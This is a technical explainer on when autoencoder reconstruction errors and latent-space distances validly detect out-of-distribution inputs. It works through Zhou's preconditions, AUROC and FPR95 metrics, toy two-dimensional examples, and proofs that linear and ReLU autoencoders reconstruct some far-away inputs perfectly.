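# When autoencoder scores validly detect out-of-distribution inputs

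## What does an autoencoder detector measure?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether a new input comes from the same distribution as a model's training data. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). The task matters because most models produce an output for any input. A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs will classify a chest X-ray as one or the other, often with high confidence. A detector can be used to withhold that classification or send the case to a person.

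An autoencoder, one of the older tools for detecting OOD inputs, is a neural network with two halves. The encoder E turns an input x into a shorter list of numbers, the latent code E(x), and the decoder D turns that code into a copy of the input, D(E(x)), with the same shape as x. The narrow layer where the halves meet is called the bottleneck. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the reconstruction error, the distance ‖x − D(E(x))‖ between an input and its copy (usually squared), averaged over many ID examples. Because the code is shorter than the input, the network can copy well only by exploiting regularities in those examples. Much of the method's appeal is that training needs no OOD data, since nobody can collect a representative sample of all possible OOD inputs.

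### Two scores from one network

A trained autoencoder gives two places to look for trouble: the output and the bottleneck.

At the output, the score is the reconstruction error. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the usual rationale that ID data lie on or near a low-dimensional surface inside the much larger space of possible inputs. The network learns to reproduce points on this surface, and its reconstruction of an input off the surface differs from the original.

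A score computed at the bottleneck compares the new input's latent code z with the codes of ID inputs. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) denotes the set of latent codes of all ID inputs by S_ID. The score can be the distance from z to the mean training code μ, or how improbable z is under a probability density fitted to the training codes. A popular distance is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training codes. It gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training codes vary little. The same formula works in other spaces too, which causes some confusion. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) separates "feature-based" distances from reconstruction methods, but its features are a classifier's internal activations, not an autoencoder's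 codes.

Researchers have long suspected that neither score is enough. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) argued that reconstruction error alone is not enough and added a distance in latent space. *ARES* (2022) focused on how to use the code and the reconstruction together. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) concluded from experiments that latent distances and densities do not always work in practice either.

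### The traditional assumption

Detection by reconstruction error assumes that a network trained to rebuild ID data will rebuild other data worse. The assumption goes back at least to Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995), who in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification* trained an autoencoder (then called an "autoassociator") on the positive examples of a class and expected it to reconstruct new positives accurately but not negatives. A follow-up, *Supervised Versus Unsupervised Binary-Learning by Feedforward Neural Networks*, reports that this method had beaten an ordinary supervised network on two of three real-world problems and matched it on the third.

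Petsche, Marcantonio and colleagues, in *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*, arrived at the same design independently. They wanted to predict breakdowns of electric motors from the spectrum of the supply current. Classifiers trained on healthy and faulty spectra from one motor scored between 92% and 100% on fresh data from that motor, but between 25% and 55% on a second one. A monitor in the field would have no labelled failures from its own motor before that motor failed. So they trained an autoencoder on each motor's healthy spectra alone, with about 320 inputs and 20 hidden units, and used the squared reconstruction error as an "anomaly metric". Hawkins, He and colleagues, in *Outlier Detection Using Replicator Neural Networks*, applied a related network to large databases, with fraud detection as one use.

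The assumption is still used. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, includes an autoencoder detector based on this assumption, which it traces to a 2014 paper by Sakurada and Yairi. It also lists the detector's main weakness, that it "can reconstruct some OOD inputs too well".

The training loss does not prevent an autoencoder from reconstructing OOD inputs well. It has terms only for ID examples, so training lowers ID errors without pushing OOD errors up. How the network reconstructs an unfamiliar input depends on its architecture and the regularities it learned. The assumption that OOD inputs have higher errors is therefore empirical, and it sometimes fails. Zhou cites several reports of autoencoders that reconstructed OOD inputs even better than ID ones.

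### What "valid" can mean

The weakest requirement for a valid autoencoder score is that it rank OOD inputs above ID inputs. Bouman and Heskes define a perfect detector as one whose lowest score on any anomaly exceeds its highest score on any normal input. No detector can achieve this when the ID and OOD distributions overlap. The best score is then the likelihood ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x), the density of x among OOD inputs divided by its density among ID inputs. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) derives this from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that no other score detects more OOD inputs at the same false-alarm rate.

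An autoencoder has no information about the numerator of that ratio. If OOD inputs were spread evenly over a bounded input space, the ideal ranking would place low-density inputs highest. For any other kind of OOD input, the ideal ranking may differ. A claim that a score ranks well is therefore always about a particular collection of OOD inputs and may not hold for another.

A more demanding requirement is that the score grow with distance from the ID data. Zhou expects something like this for OOD inputs whose codes land in the encoded training region: the further they lie from the ID domain, the larger the error "might be". A detector can rank inputs perfectly without meeting this requirement. For example, a score of 0 on every ID input and 1 on every OOD input doesn't indicate how far an OOD input is from the ID data. The error can also climb steadily with distance from the training data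 and still rank inputs poorly. If it starts below the error on difficult ID inputs, such as cluttered photographs, mildly unfamiliar inputs pass as normal.

The most ambitious use of an autoencoder score is to estimate the probability that an input is OOD. Zhou's formulation includes a decreasing function F that maps reconstruction error to the probability that an input is ID. To be useful, such a probability must be calibrated. Röchner, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Statistical Scaling of Outlier Scores*, call outlier probabilities calibrated if they match the actual fraction of outliers among observations with similar values, and they point out that rescaling scores to between 0 and 1 does not achieve this. *Bayesian autoencoders with uncertainty quantification* (2022) offers a more refined conversion, the empirical distribution function, which gives each input the fraction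 of training scores below its own. This is a percentile, and it can be far from the probability that the input is OOD. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is OOD, and that half of the OOD inputs and 1% of the ID inputs score above the 99th percentile of the training scores. Of 100,000 inputs, 50 OOD inputs and 999 ID inputs then score above that percentile. Each of them gets an "anomaly probability" of at least 0.99, but only about 5% of them are OOD.

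Calibration depends on how common OOD inputs are, which cannot be determined from ID data alone. Mittag and colleagues therefore warn against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability of abnormality.

None of these readings is a prediction that a downstream model will make a mistake. A classifier may label an OOD input correctly and an ID input incorrectly. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods of estimating a model's uncertainty twice, once by how well they detected OOD inputs and once by how well they found inputs where the model did worse than the best possible predictor. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about fifty human labels each, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.18 for OOD images similar to the training data and 0.04 for very different ones. On a collection of face photographs, the correlations were higher,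 at 0.64 and 0.47. They advise naming the decision that a score has to support before judging the score, which applies equally to autoencoders.

### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold. Raising it produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Petsche and colleagues plotted both error rates against the threshold for each motor and found that averaging several consecutive spectra before scoring greatly reduced both rates near the point where the curves cross. Their installed system reported a bad motor only if more than five of the last ten averaged spectra had errors over five standard deviations above the training mean. By the time of writing, it had encountered one failure, a clogged filter at a water pump. The daily average error rose from under one standard deviation above the mean to more than twenty. This example shows how such an alarm works,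 but a single event is weak evidence of its reliability.

Researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting half. For example, if the ID scores are 1, 2 and 3 and the OOD scores are 2, 4 and 5, the OOD input scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, ties in one and scores lower in one, so the AUROC is 7.5/9, or about 83%. Random scores give 50% on average.

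The other common figure, FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate), measures performance at a single threshold. *In or Out?* (2023) defines it as the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. This definition treats ID as the positive class, as does *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021), OOD is the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Swapping the classes leaves AUROC unchanged if the score's sign is also flipped, but it generally changes FPR95, so readers who compare figures across papers need to check which definition each paper uses.

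Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different FPR95s. A detector that scores 90% of OOD inputs above every ID input and the other 10% below every ID input has an AUROC of 90% and an FPR95 of 10%. A detector that scores every OOD input above 90% of the ID inputs but below the remaining 10% also has an AUROC of 90%, but its FPR95 is 100%, because the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is higher than every OOD score.

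Both figures depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring the error or taking its logarithm changes neither, so a high AUROC is not evidence that a score grows sensibly with distance or behaves as a probability. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) adds that AUROC is a poor guide when one class is much rarer than the other. In the example where one input in 1,000 is OOD, a detector can have a fairly high AUROC even though nearly all its alarms are false.

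### A two-dimensional example

A small example shows what the two scores measure. Let the ID data lie on the segment from (0,0) to (1,1), and let the autoencoder be linear with a single number as its code. The best such network projects each input onto the line y = x. The encoder computes z = (x + y)/√2, the position along the line, and the decoder returns (z/√2, z/√2). This network reconstructs every ID input exactly, so the training error is zero. The training codes range from 0 to √2, about 1.41.

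| Input | Latent code | Reconstruction | Reconstruction error | True distance from the ID segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3), ID | 0.42 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.71 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (100, 100) | 141.4 | (100, 100) | 0 | 140.0 |
| (100, 0) | 70.7 | (50, 50) | 70.7 | 99.0 |

The input (1,0) has a reconstruction error of 0.707, far above that of any ID input, so reconstruction error detects it. But it has the same latent code as (0.5,0.5), the midpoint of the training data. If the ID data are spread evenly along the segment, this is also the mean code, so (1,0) has a latent distance of zero from the mean and gets the most normal score possible under that measure.

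For (100,100), by contrast, any latent distance will flag the input and reconstruction error will miss it. The code is some 345 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 1.7 for the end of the training segment, but the reconstruction is perfect. If all the OOD inputs in a test set are such points, their reconstruction error equals that of every ID input, so the AUROC is 50% and the FPR95 is 100%. Zhou sets two conditions for trusting the error, and this point fails the first, that the input's code lie in the encoded training region. Bouman and Heskes, who also use data on the diagonal as an illustration, prove that every linear autoencoder at its optimum perfectly reconstructs some points arbitrarily far from its training data.

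The last column of the table explains the pattern. Reconstruction error here is the distance from an input to the whole line y = x, which is the network's learned range (the set of outputs it can produce). The ID data occupy only a short segment of that line. If the point on the line nearest the input falls within that segment, as it does for (1,0), the error equals the distance from the input to the data. Otherwise the error understates that distance, by 28 units for (100,0) and by 140 for (100,100), where the error is zero.

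Statisticians knew this geometry from principal component analysis, which fits a flat subspace to data and which a linear autoencoder reproduces at its optimum. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) defines an outlier as a point far from the subspace, far from the bulk of the data within it, or both, and plots the two distances against each other. In its terms, the input (1,0) is an "orthogonal outlier", (100,0) is a "bad leverage point" and (100,100) is a "good leverage point". *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) explains that good leverage points are called good because they can make the fitted subspace more accurate. This doesn't help someone who wants to detect them.

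In this example, the two scores can be combined to give the true distance from the segment. For (100,0), the error is 70.7 and the code overshoots the end of the training range by 69.3, so by Pythagoras the distance is 99.0. This works because the decoder preserves lengths, so one unit along the code is one unit along the line. A nonlinear decoder stretches some parts of the latent space and squeezes others, so a given latent distance can correspond to a large change in the input or to almost none. Anyone who combines the two scores then has to decide how to weight them.

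## Under what conditions is reconstruction error a valid sign?

In the two-dimensional example, the same network gives an informative error for (1,0) and a misleading one for (100,100), so whether the error can be trusted depends on the input as well as the network. Zhou proposes two conditions for telling such cases apart.

### Zhou's argument

The argument starts from the set X of all ID images of a given size. Every other possible image of that size counts as OOD. The encoder maps X onto the encoded training region, S_ID, and the OOD images onto another set of codes, S_OOD.

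No image is both ID and OOD, but an ID image and an OOD image can share a code because a code holds less information than an image. For example, the encoder gives (1,0) and (0.5,0.5) the same code. Zhou therefore divides the OOD images into those whose codes fall inside S_ID and those whose codes fall outside it.

Suppose the decoder turns every code in S_ID into an ID image. If an OOD image has a code inside S_ID, its reconstruction is an ID image and must differ from the input, so the error is greater than zero. This argument does not apply to an OOD image with a code outside S_ID. Training did not directly constrain what the decoder does with that code, so the decoder may return an exact copy of the input. In Zhou's example, an autoencoder without bias terms (constants added at each layer) perfectly reproduces an image of all zeros.

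This gives two preconditions for treating the reconstruction error of an input r as valid:

- The latent precondition: the code E(r) lies in S_ID.
- The decoder precondition: the decoder has enough reconstructive power to map S_ID back to the ID domain, so that D(f) is in X for every code f in S_ID.

The latent precondition has to hold for each input separately, even when the trained network meets the decoder precondition. The same autoencoder's reconstruction error can therefore be a valid sign for one input and not for another.

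An input that fails the latent precondition can still have a large error, but a large error is no longer guaranteed. For example, the code of (100,0) is far outside S_ID, yet its error of 70.7 would exceed any reasonable detection threshold. *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection* (Senellart, Solal and colleagues, 2026) cites Zhou for the claim that the latent precondition is necessary, but the claim there is about reconstructing a healthy version of an abnormal brain scan. That is harder than detection, because the output has to be correct and not just different from the input.

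A code can also lie between the codes of ID inputs without lying in S_ID. In *OCGAN*, Perera, Nallapati and Xiang (2019) trained an autoencoder on handwritten 8s and decoded points along a path between the codes of two 8s. Some of the outputs looked like a 1. The encoder maps a real 1 to such a point, so its reconstruction error is low. They therefore required every code in the latent space to decode to an image of the training class. This extends the decoder precondition from S_ID to the whole latent space, and a network that met it would not need the latent precondition.

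### Why the error gives only one of two factors

Zhou turns the argument into a formula for the probability that r is ID. An ID input either has a code in S_ID or does not, so

P(r ∈ X) = P(r ∈ X and E(r) ∈ S_ID) + P(r ∈ X and E(r) ∉ S_ID).

The last term is zero, because S_ID contains the codes of all ID inputs by definition. The product rule of probability then gives

P(r ∈ X) = P(r ∈ X | E(r) ∈ S_ID) × P(E(r) ∈ S_ID).

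For the conditional factor, Zhou substitutes a decreasing function F of the reconstruction error:

P(r ∈ X) = F(Dist(r, D(E(r)))) × P(E(r) ∈ S_ID).

The error thus helps to estimate how likely an input is to be ID, given that its code belongs to the encoded training region. Using the error alone amounts to setting the other factor, the probability that the code belongs to that region, to 1. With (100,100), the error is zero and F takes its highest value, but the code is certainly outside S_ID, so the product is zero. With (1,0), the code is certainly inside, and the product is low only because the error is high. If F is 0.95 and the code has a 2% chance of belonging to S_ID, the probability that the input is ID is 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019.

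The decomposition follows from ordinary probability theory, but estimating its factors separately requires an extra assumption. Zhou estimates the conditional factor from the error and the membership factor from the code, which is justified only if the code contains no further information about how to interpret the error. In practice it often does. An error of 0.2 may be normal for a cluttered street scene but unusually high for a picture of clear sky, and the code usually contains enough information to determine which of the two the image resembles.

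Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues (2018) derived a similar product for probability densities in *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders* and stated the corresponding assumption explicitly. They model an ID input as a point on the surface of possible decoder outputs plus some noise. Near the reconstruction, they approximate the surface with a tangent plane and split the input into a part along the plane and a part perpendicular to it. If the two parts are statistically independent, the density of the input is the product of their densities. The reconstruction error affects only the perpendicular factor. The other factor is the density of the latent code, corrected for how much the decoder stretches the latent space at that point. This correction is one way to weight the two scores when the decoder does not preserve lengths. They then compare the resulting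 density with a threshold.

### A lower bound on the error

Zhou expects a larger error for an OOD input whose code lies in S_ID. The preconditions imply something more definite, though Zhou's paper does not draw the inference. If E(r) is in S_ID, the decoder precondition places the reconstruction D(E(r)) in X. The distance from r to one member of X cannot be smaller than the distance from r to the nearest member, so

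‖r − D(E(r))‖ ≥ dist(r, X),

where dist(r, X) is the distance from r to the nearest ID input. An OOD input that lies 5 units from every ID input must have an error of at least 5. This holds whatever the architecture, the number of latent dimensions or the training method, as long as the error and the distance use the same measure.

In the two-dimensional example, X is the segment and S_ID is the range of codes from 0 to 1.41. The decoder turns each of these codes into a point on the segment, so the decoder precondition holds. The point (1,0) has a code inside the range, and its error equals its distance from the segment, the smallest value the bound allows. The points (100,0) and (100,100) have codes outside the range, and their errors are smaller than their distances from the segment.

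A real network will meet neither precondition exactly, but the bound weakens gradually as the violations grow. Suppose that the decoder's outputs for codes in S_ID lie within η of X, that E(r) lies within ρ of S_ID, and that moving a code by one unit changes the decoder's output by at most L units. The triangle inequality then gives an error of at least dist(r, X) − η − Lρ. A small ρ lowers this bound only slightly if L is small, but can make it too low to be informative if L is large.

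Experiments on brain scans by Senellart and colleagues suggest that neither ρ nor L can be assumed to be small. They used a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder whose encoder maps each input to a narrow distribution of codes, with a penalty of weight β that pulls these distributions towards the origin of the latent space. They trained 30 copies that differed only in their random seeds, and gave each one healthy scans and scans with simulated Alzheimer's disease. In every copy, the codes of the two groups were at least ten times as far apart as the codes of two healthy groups. Copies with a larger gap were worse at producing a healthy version of a diseased scan. They conclude that neither the encoder nor the decoder is smooth enough. Their measure compares whole groups of codes, each approximated by a Gaussian distribution, so it does not show which individual scans fall outside S_ID.

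### ID inputs also need accurate copies

The bound applies to OOD inputs, but detection also requires low errors on ID inputs, and neither precondition as written ensures them. Zhou describes a decoder that can "bridge" the ID images and their codes, which suggests accurate copying, but the formula requires only that the output be some ID image.

Reversing the decoder in the two-dimensional example while keeping the encoder shows the difference. The code of (0,0) now produces (1,1), the code of (0.2,0.2) produces (0.8,0.8), and so on. Every code in S_ID still decodes to a point on the segment, so the decoder precondition holds. But every ID input except the midpoint is now reconstructed as a different ID input. If the ID data are spread evenly along the segment, their errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1.41. The OOD input (1,0) still has an error of 0.71, which is the median ID error,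 so a test set of such points gives an AUROC of 50%.

Low ID errors therefore also require D(E(x)) to be close to x for every ID input x. If no ID error exceeds ε, then any OOD input that meets the latent precondition and lies farther than ε from X has a higher error than every ID input, so the error ranks all such inputs perfectly. Without a bound on ID errors, the preconditions do not guarantee anything about ranking.

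*Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection* (Bauer, 2026) proposes that f(x) = x should hold if and only if x is a normal input, where f is the whole map from input to reconstruction. The "if" half requires accurate reconstruction of normal inputs, which Zhou's formula omits, and the "only if" half rules out perfect reconstruction of any other input, whatever its code. Zhou's preconditions, with exact reconstruction of normal inputs added, imply Bauer's condition for all inputs whose codes lie in S_ID.

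This condition, which Bauer considers sufficient for detection, is sufficient only when there is no noise. For example, a map that moves each input 0.1% of the way towards the nearest ID input satisfies the condition, because it leaves ID inputs unchanged and alters everything else. Yet its error on (1,0) is only 0.0007, which measurement noise could easily hide. Bauer does introduce a positive threshold to handle numerical noise and imperfect reconstruction, but detection then requires errors large enough to exceed it. Bauer also describes a stricter option, a projection whose possible outputs are exactly the ID inputs. For such a map, the lower bound holds for every input. Bauer adds that a smaller bottleneck does not guarantee this behaviour. The linear network in the two-dimensional example has a bottleneck of a single number, the smallest possible, and still reproduces the entire line.

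Ordinary training rewards accurate copying of ID data, but the shape of the data sometimes makes this impossible, even for a large network. *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding* (Batson, Haaf and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem with particle physics in mind. Its simplest case is data on a circle, where a single angle specifies each position. An autoencoder with a single latent number still cannot copy the whole circle accurately, because the angle jumps from 360° back to 0° and a neural network built from continuous functions cannot reproduce the jump.

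Suppose the ID data fill the circumference of a circle of radius 1 and the autoencoder's code is a single number. As a pair of opposite points moves halfway round the circle, the points swap places, so the difference between their codes changes sign. The difference changes continuously, so it must be zero at some position. There, two ID inputs that are 2 units apart share a code and therefore a reconstruction, so at least one of them has an error of 1 or more. The centre of the circle is OOD and lies exactly 1 unit from every ID input. If it meets the latent precondition and the decoder produces only points on the circle, its error is exactly 1. At least one ID input then has an error as large as the centre's or larger, however long the autoencoder is trained.

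The affected inputs can be rare. In *Enhancing anomaly detection with topology-aware autoencoders*, Ngairangbam, Rozwoda and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 400,000 points from the surface of a sphere. With two latent dimensions, the network made very large errors on its worst points, which clustered around one place on the sphere. With three, it reproduced even the worst points almost exactly. A small cluster of bad points hardly changes the AUROC, but it repeatedly produces false alarms on the same kind of ID input. Batson and colleagues therefore say that a successful autoencoder must reconstruct its training data near-perfectly, or at least uniformly.

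### What the bound leaves open

Even with accurate copies, the bound is weak for OOD inputs close to X. If ID errors run up to 0.05 and an OOD input lies 0.01 from the nearest ID input, its error can be as low as 0.01 under the bound, which is lower than that of many ID inputs. Images with small defects or faint lesions often lie close to X because most of the image is normal.

The bound is zero for some OOD inputs. Zhou defines OOD as lying outside X, but a distribution can differ from the training distribution and still produce only inputs that belong to X. Batson and colleagues give the example of searching for the Higgs boson in collisions that leave four muons. The momenta in background and Higgs events obey the same conservation laws, so both kinds of event lie on the same surface. Background events cover a broad range of total mass, while Higgs events are concentrated at a single value.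 Each Higgs event could also have been a background event, so the particle can be detected only from the excess of events at that mass. An autoencoder that reconstructs the background perfectly will also reconstruct the Higgs events perfectly.

The bound also fails to fix the order of two OOD inputs, because it limits the error only from below. Consider another network for the segment data. Its encoder keeps the first coordinate and drops the second, and its decoder writes the code twice, so (x, y) becomes (x, x). This network copies every ID input exactly and meets the decoder precondition, so the training loss gives no reason to prefer the original projection. Now compare two inputs whose codes are both in S_ID:

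| Input | Latent code | Reconstruction | Reconstruction error | Distance from X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (0, 1.2) | 0 | (0, 0) | 1.20 | 0.85 |

The input closer to the ID data has the larger error. The errors would be in the correct order if the network always returned the nearest ID input, but the preconditions don't require that, and for some tasks it would be the wrong goal. For images with local defects, Bauer prefers a "conservative projection", which returns the normal image that differs from the input in the fewest pixels. This helps locate a scratch because the rest of the image stays unchanged. The returned image may not be the nearest normal image in Euclidean distance, so a larger correction doesn't necessarily mean that the input is farther from the normal images.

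### Turning an error into a probability

The remaining part of Zhou's formula, F, converts the error into a conditional probability. Zhou describes F as "a certain monotonically decreasing function" but does not prove that such a function exists.

The preconditions do settle its value at the extremes. If E(r) is in S_ID and the error is exactly zero, then r equals its own reconstruction, which is in X, so r is certainly ID and F(0) = 1. If no ID error exceeds ε, an input with a larger error is certainly OOD and F must be zero. Most inputs that are difficult to judge lie between these values, and there the answer depends on what OOD inputs the detector meets. Among inputs with codes in S_ID, let π be the share that are ID, and let p_id(e) and p_ood(e) be the densities of the error e for ID and OOD inputs. Bayes' rule gives

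P(ID | e) = π p_id(e) / (π p_id(e) + (1 − π) p_ood(e)).

This probability decreases with e only if the ratio p_ood(e)/p_id(e) increases with e, which it may not do. Suppose the ID photographs are detailed and have errors near 0.1, while the OOD inputs are smooth images that lie close to X and have errors near 0.03. Within that range, a lower error is evidence that the input is OOD, so a decreasing F ranks the inputs in the wrong order.

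For the actual detector, Zhou sets F to the share of ID inputs with larger errors, estimated from a Gaussian fitted to validation errors. This is a sensible way to put several errors on a common scale. But F is then a percentile, so the factorisation is best read as a reason to use both scores, not as a source of calibrated probabilities.

### The tension between the two preconditions

To use the formula, a detector must determine whether a code lies in S_ID. Nobody can observe S_ID directly, only the codes of a finite number of ID inputs, and estimating a region or a density from scattered points gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. Zhou therefore forces the ID codes into a small, known space during training. As the space shrinks, the network has to use more of it to keep reconstructing its inputs, so S_ID comes to fill it. The detector then only has to check whether a code lies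 in the known space. Zhou argues that S_ID fills the space "in principle" but does not prove it.

The same compression makes the decoder's task harder. A smaller latent space can distinguish fewer ID images, and the decoder cannot recover detail that the encoder has discarded. Perera and colleagues found in 2019 that using fewer latent dimensions makes it easier to ensure that every code decodes to an image of the training class, but the loss of detail eventually harms detection. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation under Distribution Shift via Difference Reconstruction* (2026) explains that when a network reconstructs an input from the features used for a prediction, the error reflects both real uncertainty about the prediction and information lost while extracting the features. The two cannot be separated using the error alone.

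A variation on the two-dimensional example shows that there may be no good latent size. In this version, the ID data fill a strip around the line y = x that extends 0.05 to either side at one end and widens to 0.3 at the other. With one latent number, the network projects every input onto the line. An OOD input 0.2 from the line at the narrow end then has an error of 0.2, while an ID input at the edge of the wide end has an error of 0.3, so any threshold that flags the OOD input also flags the ID input. With two latent numbers, the network can copy every input exactly, so all errors are zero and can't distinguish OOD inputs from ID ones.

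For ID data that lie on a sphere, Ngairangbam and colleagues used three latent numbers and rescaled them so that every code also lay on a sphere. The autoencoder could then copy the ID data accurately, but little else. This method requires knowing the shape of the ID data in advance. For some particle collisions, we can derive the shape from conservation laws, but we have no comparable source for photographs.

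An autoencoder's latent space can be too small or too large for good detection, but how much its size matters depends on the data. In 2018, *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* varied the bottleneck from 2 to 798 dimensions for networks trained on one handwritten digit at a time. When the ID digit was 2, the AUROC of the reconstruction error rose from 87% with two dimensions to 90% with four, then fell to 65% with 798. When the ID digit was 1, it stayed above 99% at every size. *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics* (2025) compared 4, 8 and 12 latent dimensions on particle-collision data, training five networks for each size. Larger latent spaces lowered the training loss, but the standard autoencoder's detection generally got worse and varied more between networks.

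Senellart and colleagues trained β-VAEs with twelve combinations of latent size and β. Networks with less constrained latent spaces reconstructed healthy brains better but were worse at locating simulated disease. At 64 latent dimensions, raising β from 1 to 50 increased the mean squared error on healthy scans from 0.00114 to 0.00126, but it also raised the average precision for finding the altered parts of mildly affected brains from 48% to 56%. In their main comparison, the model with the lowest error on healthy scans was the worst detector. The constraint made little difference in a simpler task on real data. When they used whole-scan scores to separate 50 Alzheimer's patients from 50 healthy people, every model tested this way had an AUROC of about 81%.

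If ID error is a poor guide to the right amount of compression, another criterion is needed. Zhou found that with a single decoder, the AUROC first rose and then fell quickly as the constraint on the latent space was relaxed, and noted that the best setting is hard to find without OOD validation data. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (2024) proves that a suitable latent dimension stops an autoencoder from simply copying its input. However, finding that dimension required looking at the detection results, which the paper itself calls undesirable.

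## What happens when the latent code lies outside the encoded training region?

Some OOD inputs have codes outside S_ID and are still reconstructed almost unchanged. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) calls accurate reconstruction of OOD inputs "outlier reconstruction" and describes a region of low reconstruction error that extends beyond the training data. The score becomes less reliable when the OOD inputs that a detector has to find in practice fall in the part of this region outside the training data.

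The simplest case is Zhou's all-zero image. In a network without bias terms, each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and applies an activation function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. If every pixel is zero, every layer outputs zeros, so the network reconstructs the image exactly whatever its weights are, even if every ID image is bright and has a code far from zero.

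Multiplying the input of a bias-free ReLU network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Dimming a photograph to a tenth of its brightness therefore cuts its reconstruction error to a tenth, and a network that reproduces an image perfectly also reproduces every brighter and darker version of it. With bias terms, the scaling is no longer exact, but a network can still reproduce inputs far from its training data.

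### The proof for linear networks

Bouman and Heskes prove this for principal component analysis and linear autoencoders, building on a 1988 analysis by Bourlard and Kamp. Let V be a matrix whose d columns are the directions in which the training data vary most. The columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. For an input a, written as a row of numbers with the training mean subtracted, the code is aV and the reconstruction is aVVᵀ. If a lies in the learned subspace, then a = cVᵀ for some list c of d numbers, and

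aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a,

because VᵀV is the identity matrix. The reconstruction equals the input, so the error is zero.

This calculation does not limit the size of c. Suppose the training data, once projected onto the subspace, all lie within distance R of their mean. A point in the subspace at distance R + δ from that mean is then at least δ away from every training input, because projecting an input onto the subspace never moves it further from other points in the subspace. Such a point exists for any δ, however large, and its reconstruction error is zero.

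A linear autoencoder can use different codes for the same subspace without changing its output. At the optimum, its encoder is VC and its decoder is C⁻¹Vᵀ for some invertible matrix C, which cancels in their product to leave VVᵀ. With bias terms, the optimal autoencoder subtracts the training mean before encoding and adds it back after decoding, so the subspace passes through the mean but still extends without limit.

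The proof shows that some inputs arbitrarily far from the training data have zero reconstruction error, but it doesn't show that such inputs are common. With 784 pixels and 32 latent numbers, the zero-error inputs form a 32-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space, and an input drawn at random will almost never lie exactly in it. Inputs can also be arbitrarily far away only if their values can grow without limit, as some sensor readings can. If pixels run from 0 to 1, two 784-pixel images can be at most 28 units apart.

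### ReLU and sigmoid networks far from the data

Most autoencoders are nonlinear, but a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each unit is either on and passes its input through, or off and returns zero. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network computes Γx + B, where Γ is a fixed matrix and B is a fixed vector. There are only finitely many patterns, so as an input moves away from the data in a straight line, the pattern eventually stops changing and the network is linear from there on.

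ReLU networks can become linear soon after the input leaves the training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) found that this happens "almost immediately" outside the training range, and proved that two-layer networks trained by gradient descent converge quickly to a linear function along any direction from the origin. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns against overstating this theorem, which describes what gradient descent converges to. The argument from the finite number of activation patterns holds for any weights, but it doesn't show how far out the last change of pattern occurs.

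Linearity alone does not produce a low error. For an input tv, where v is a direction and t is large, the error is ‖t(v − Γv) − B‖. It stays bounded only if Γv = v, which can hold for at most d independent directions when the bottleneck has d numbers. In every other direction, the error eventually grows in proportion to t, but the growth can be slow. If B is zero and Γ shrinks v by 1%, an input 40 units from the origin has an error of only 0.4.

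A ReLU version of the earlier two-dimensional example shows what the nonlinearity changes. The ID data again lie on the segment from (0,0) to (1,1). The encoder adds a bias of 0.1 to the position along the diagonal before applying the ReLU, and the decoder subtracts it again:

z = ReLU((x + y)/√2 + 0.1).

The ReLU unit is active for every ID input and for (100,100), so the network still reproduces that point exactly. For (−100,−100), the unit is inactive, so the code is zero, the output is (−0.07,−0.07) and the error is 141.3. The ReLU therefore prevents exact reconstruction at only one end of the line. Bouman and Heskes use a network of this kind to show that their result for linear autoencoders also holds for some nonlinear ones.

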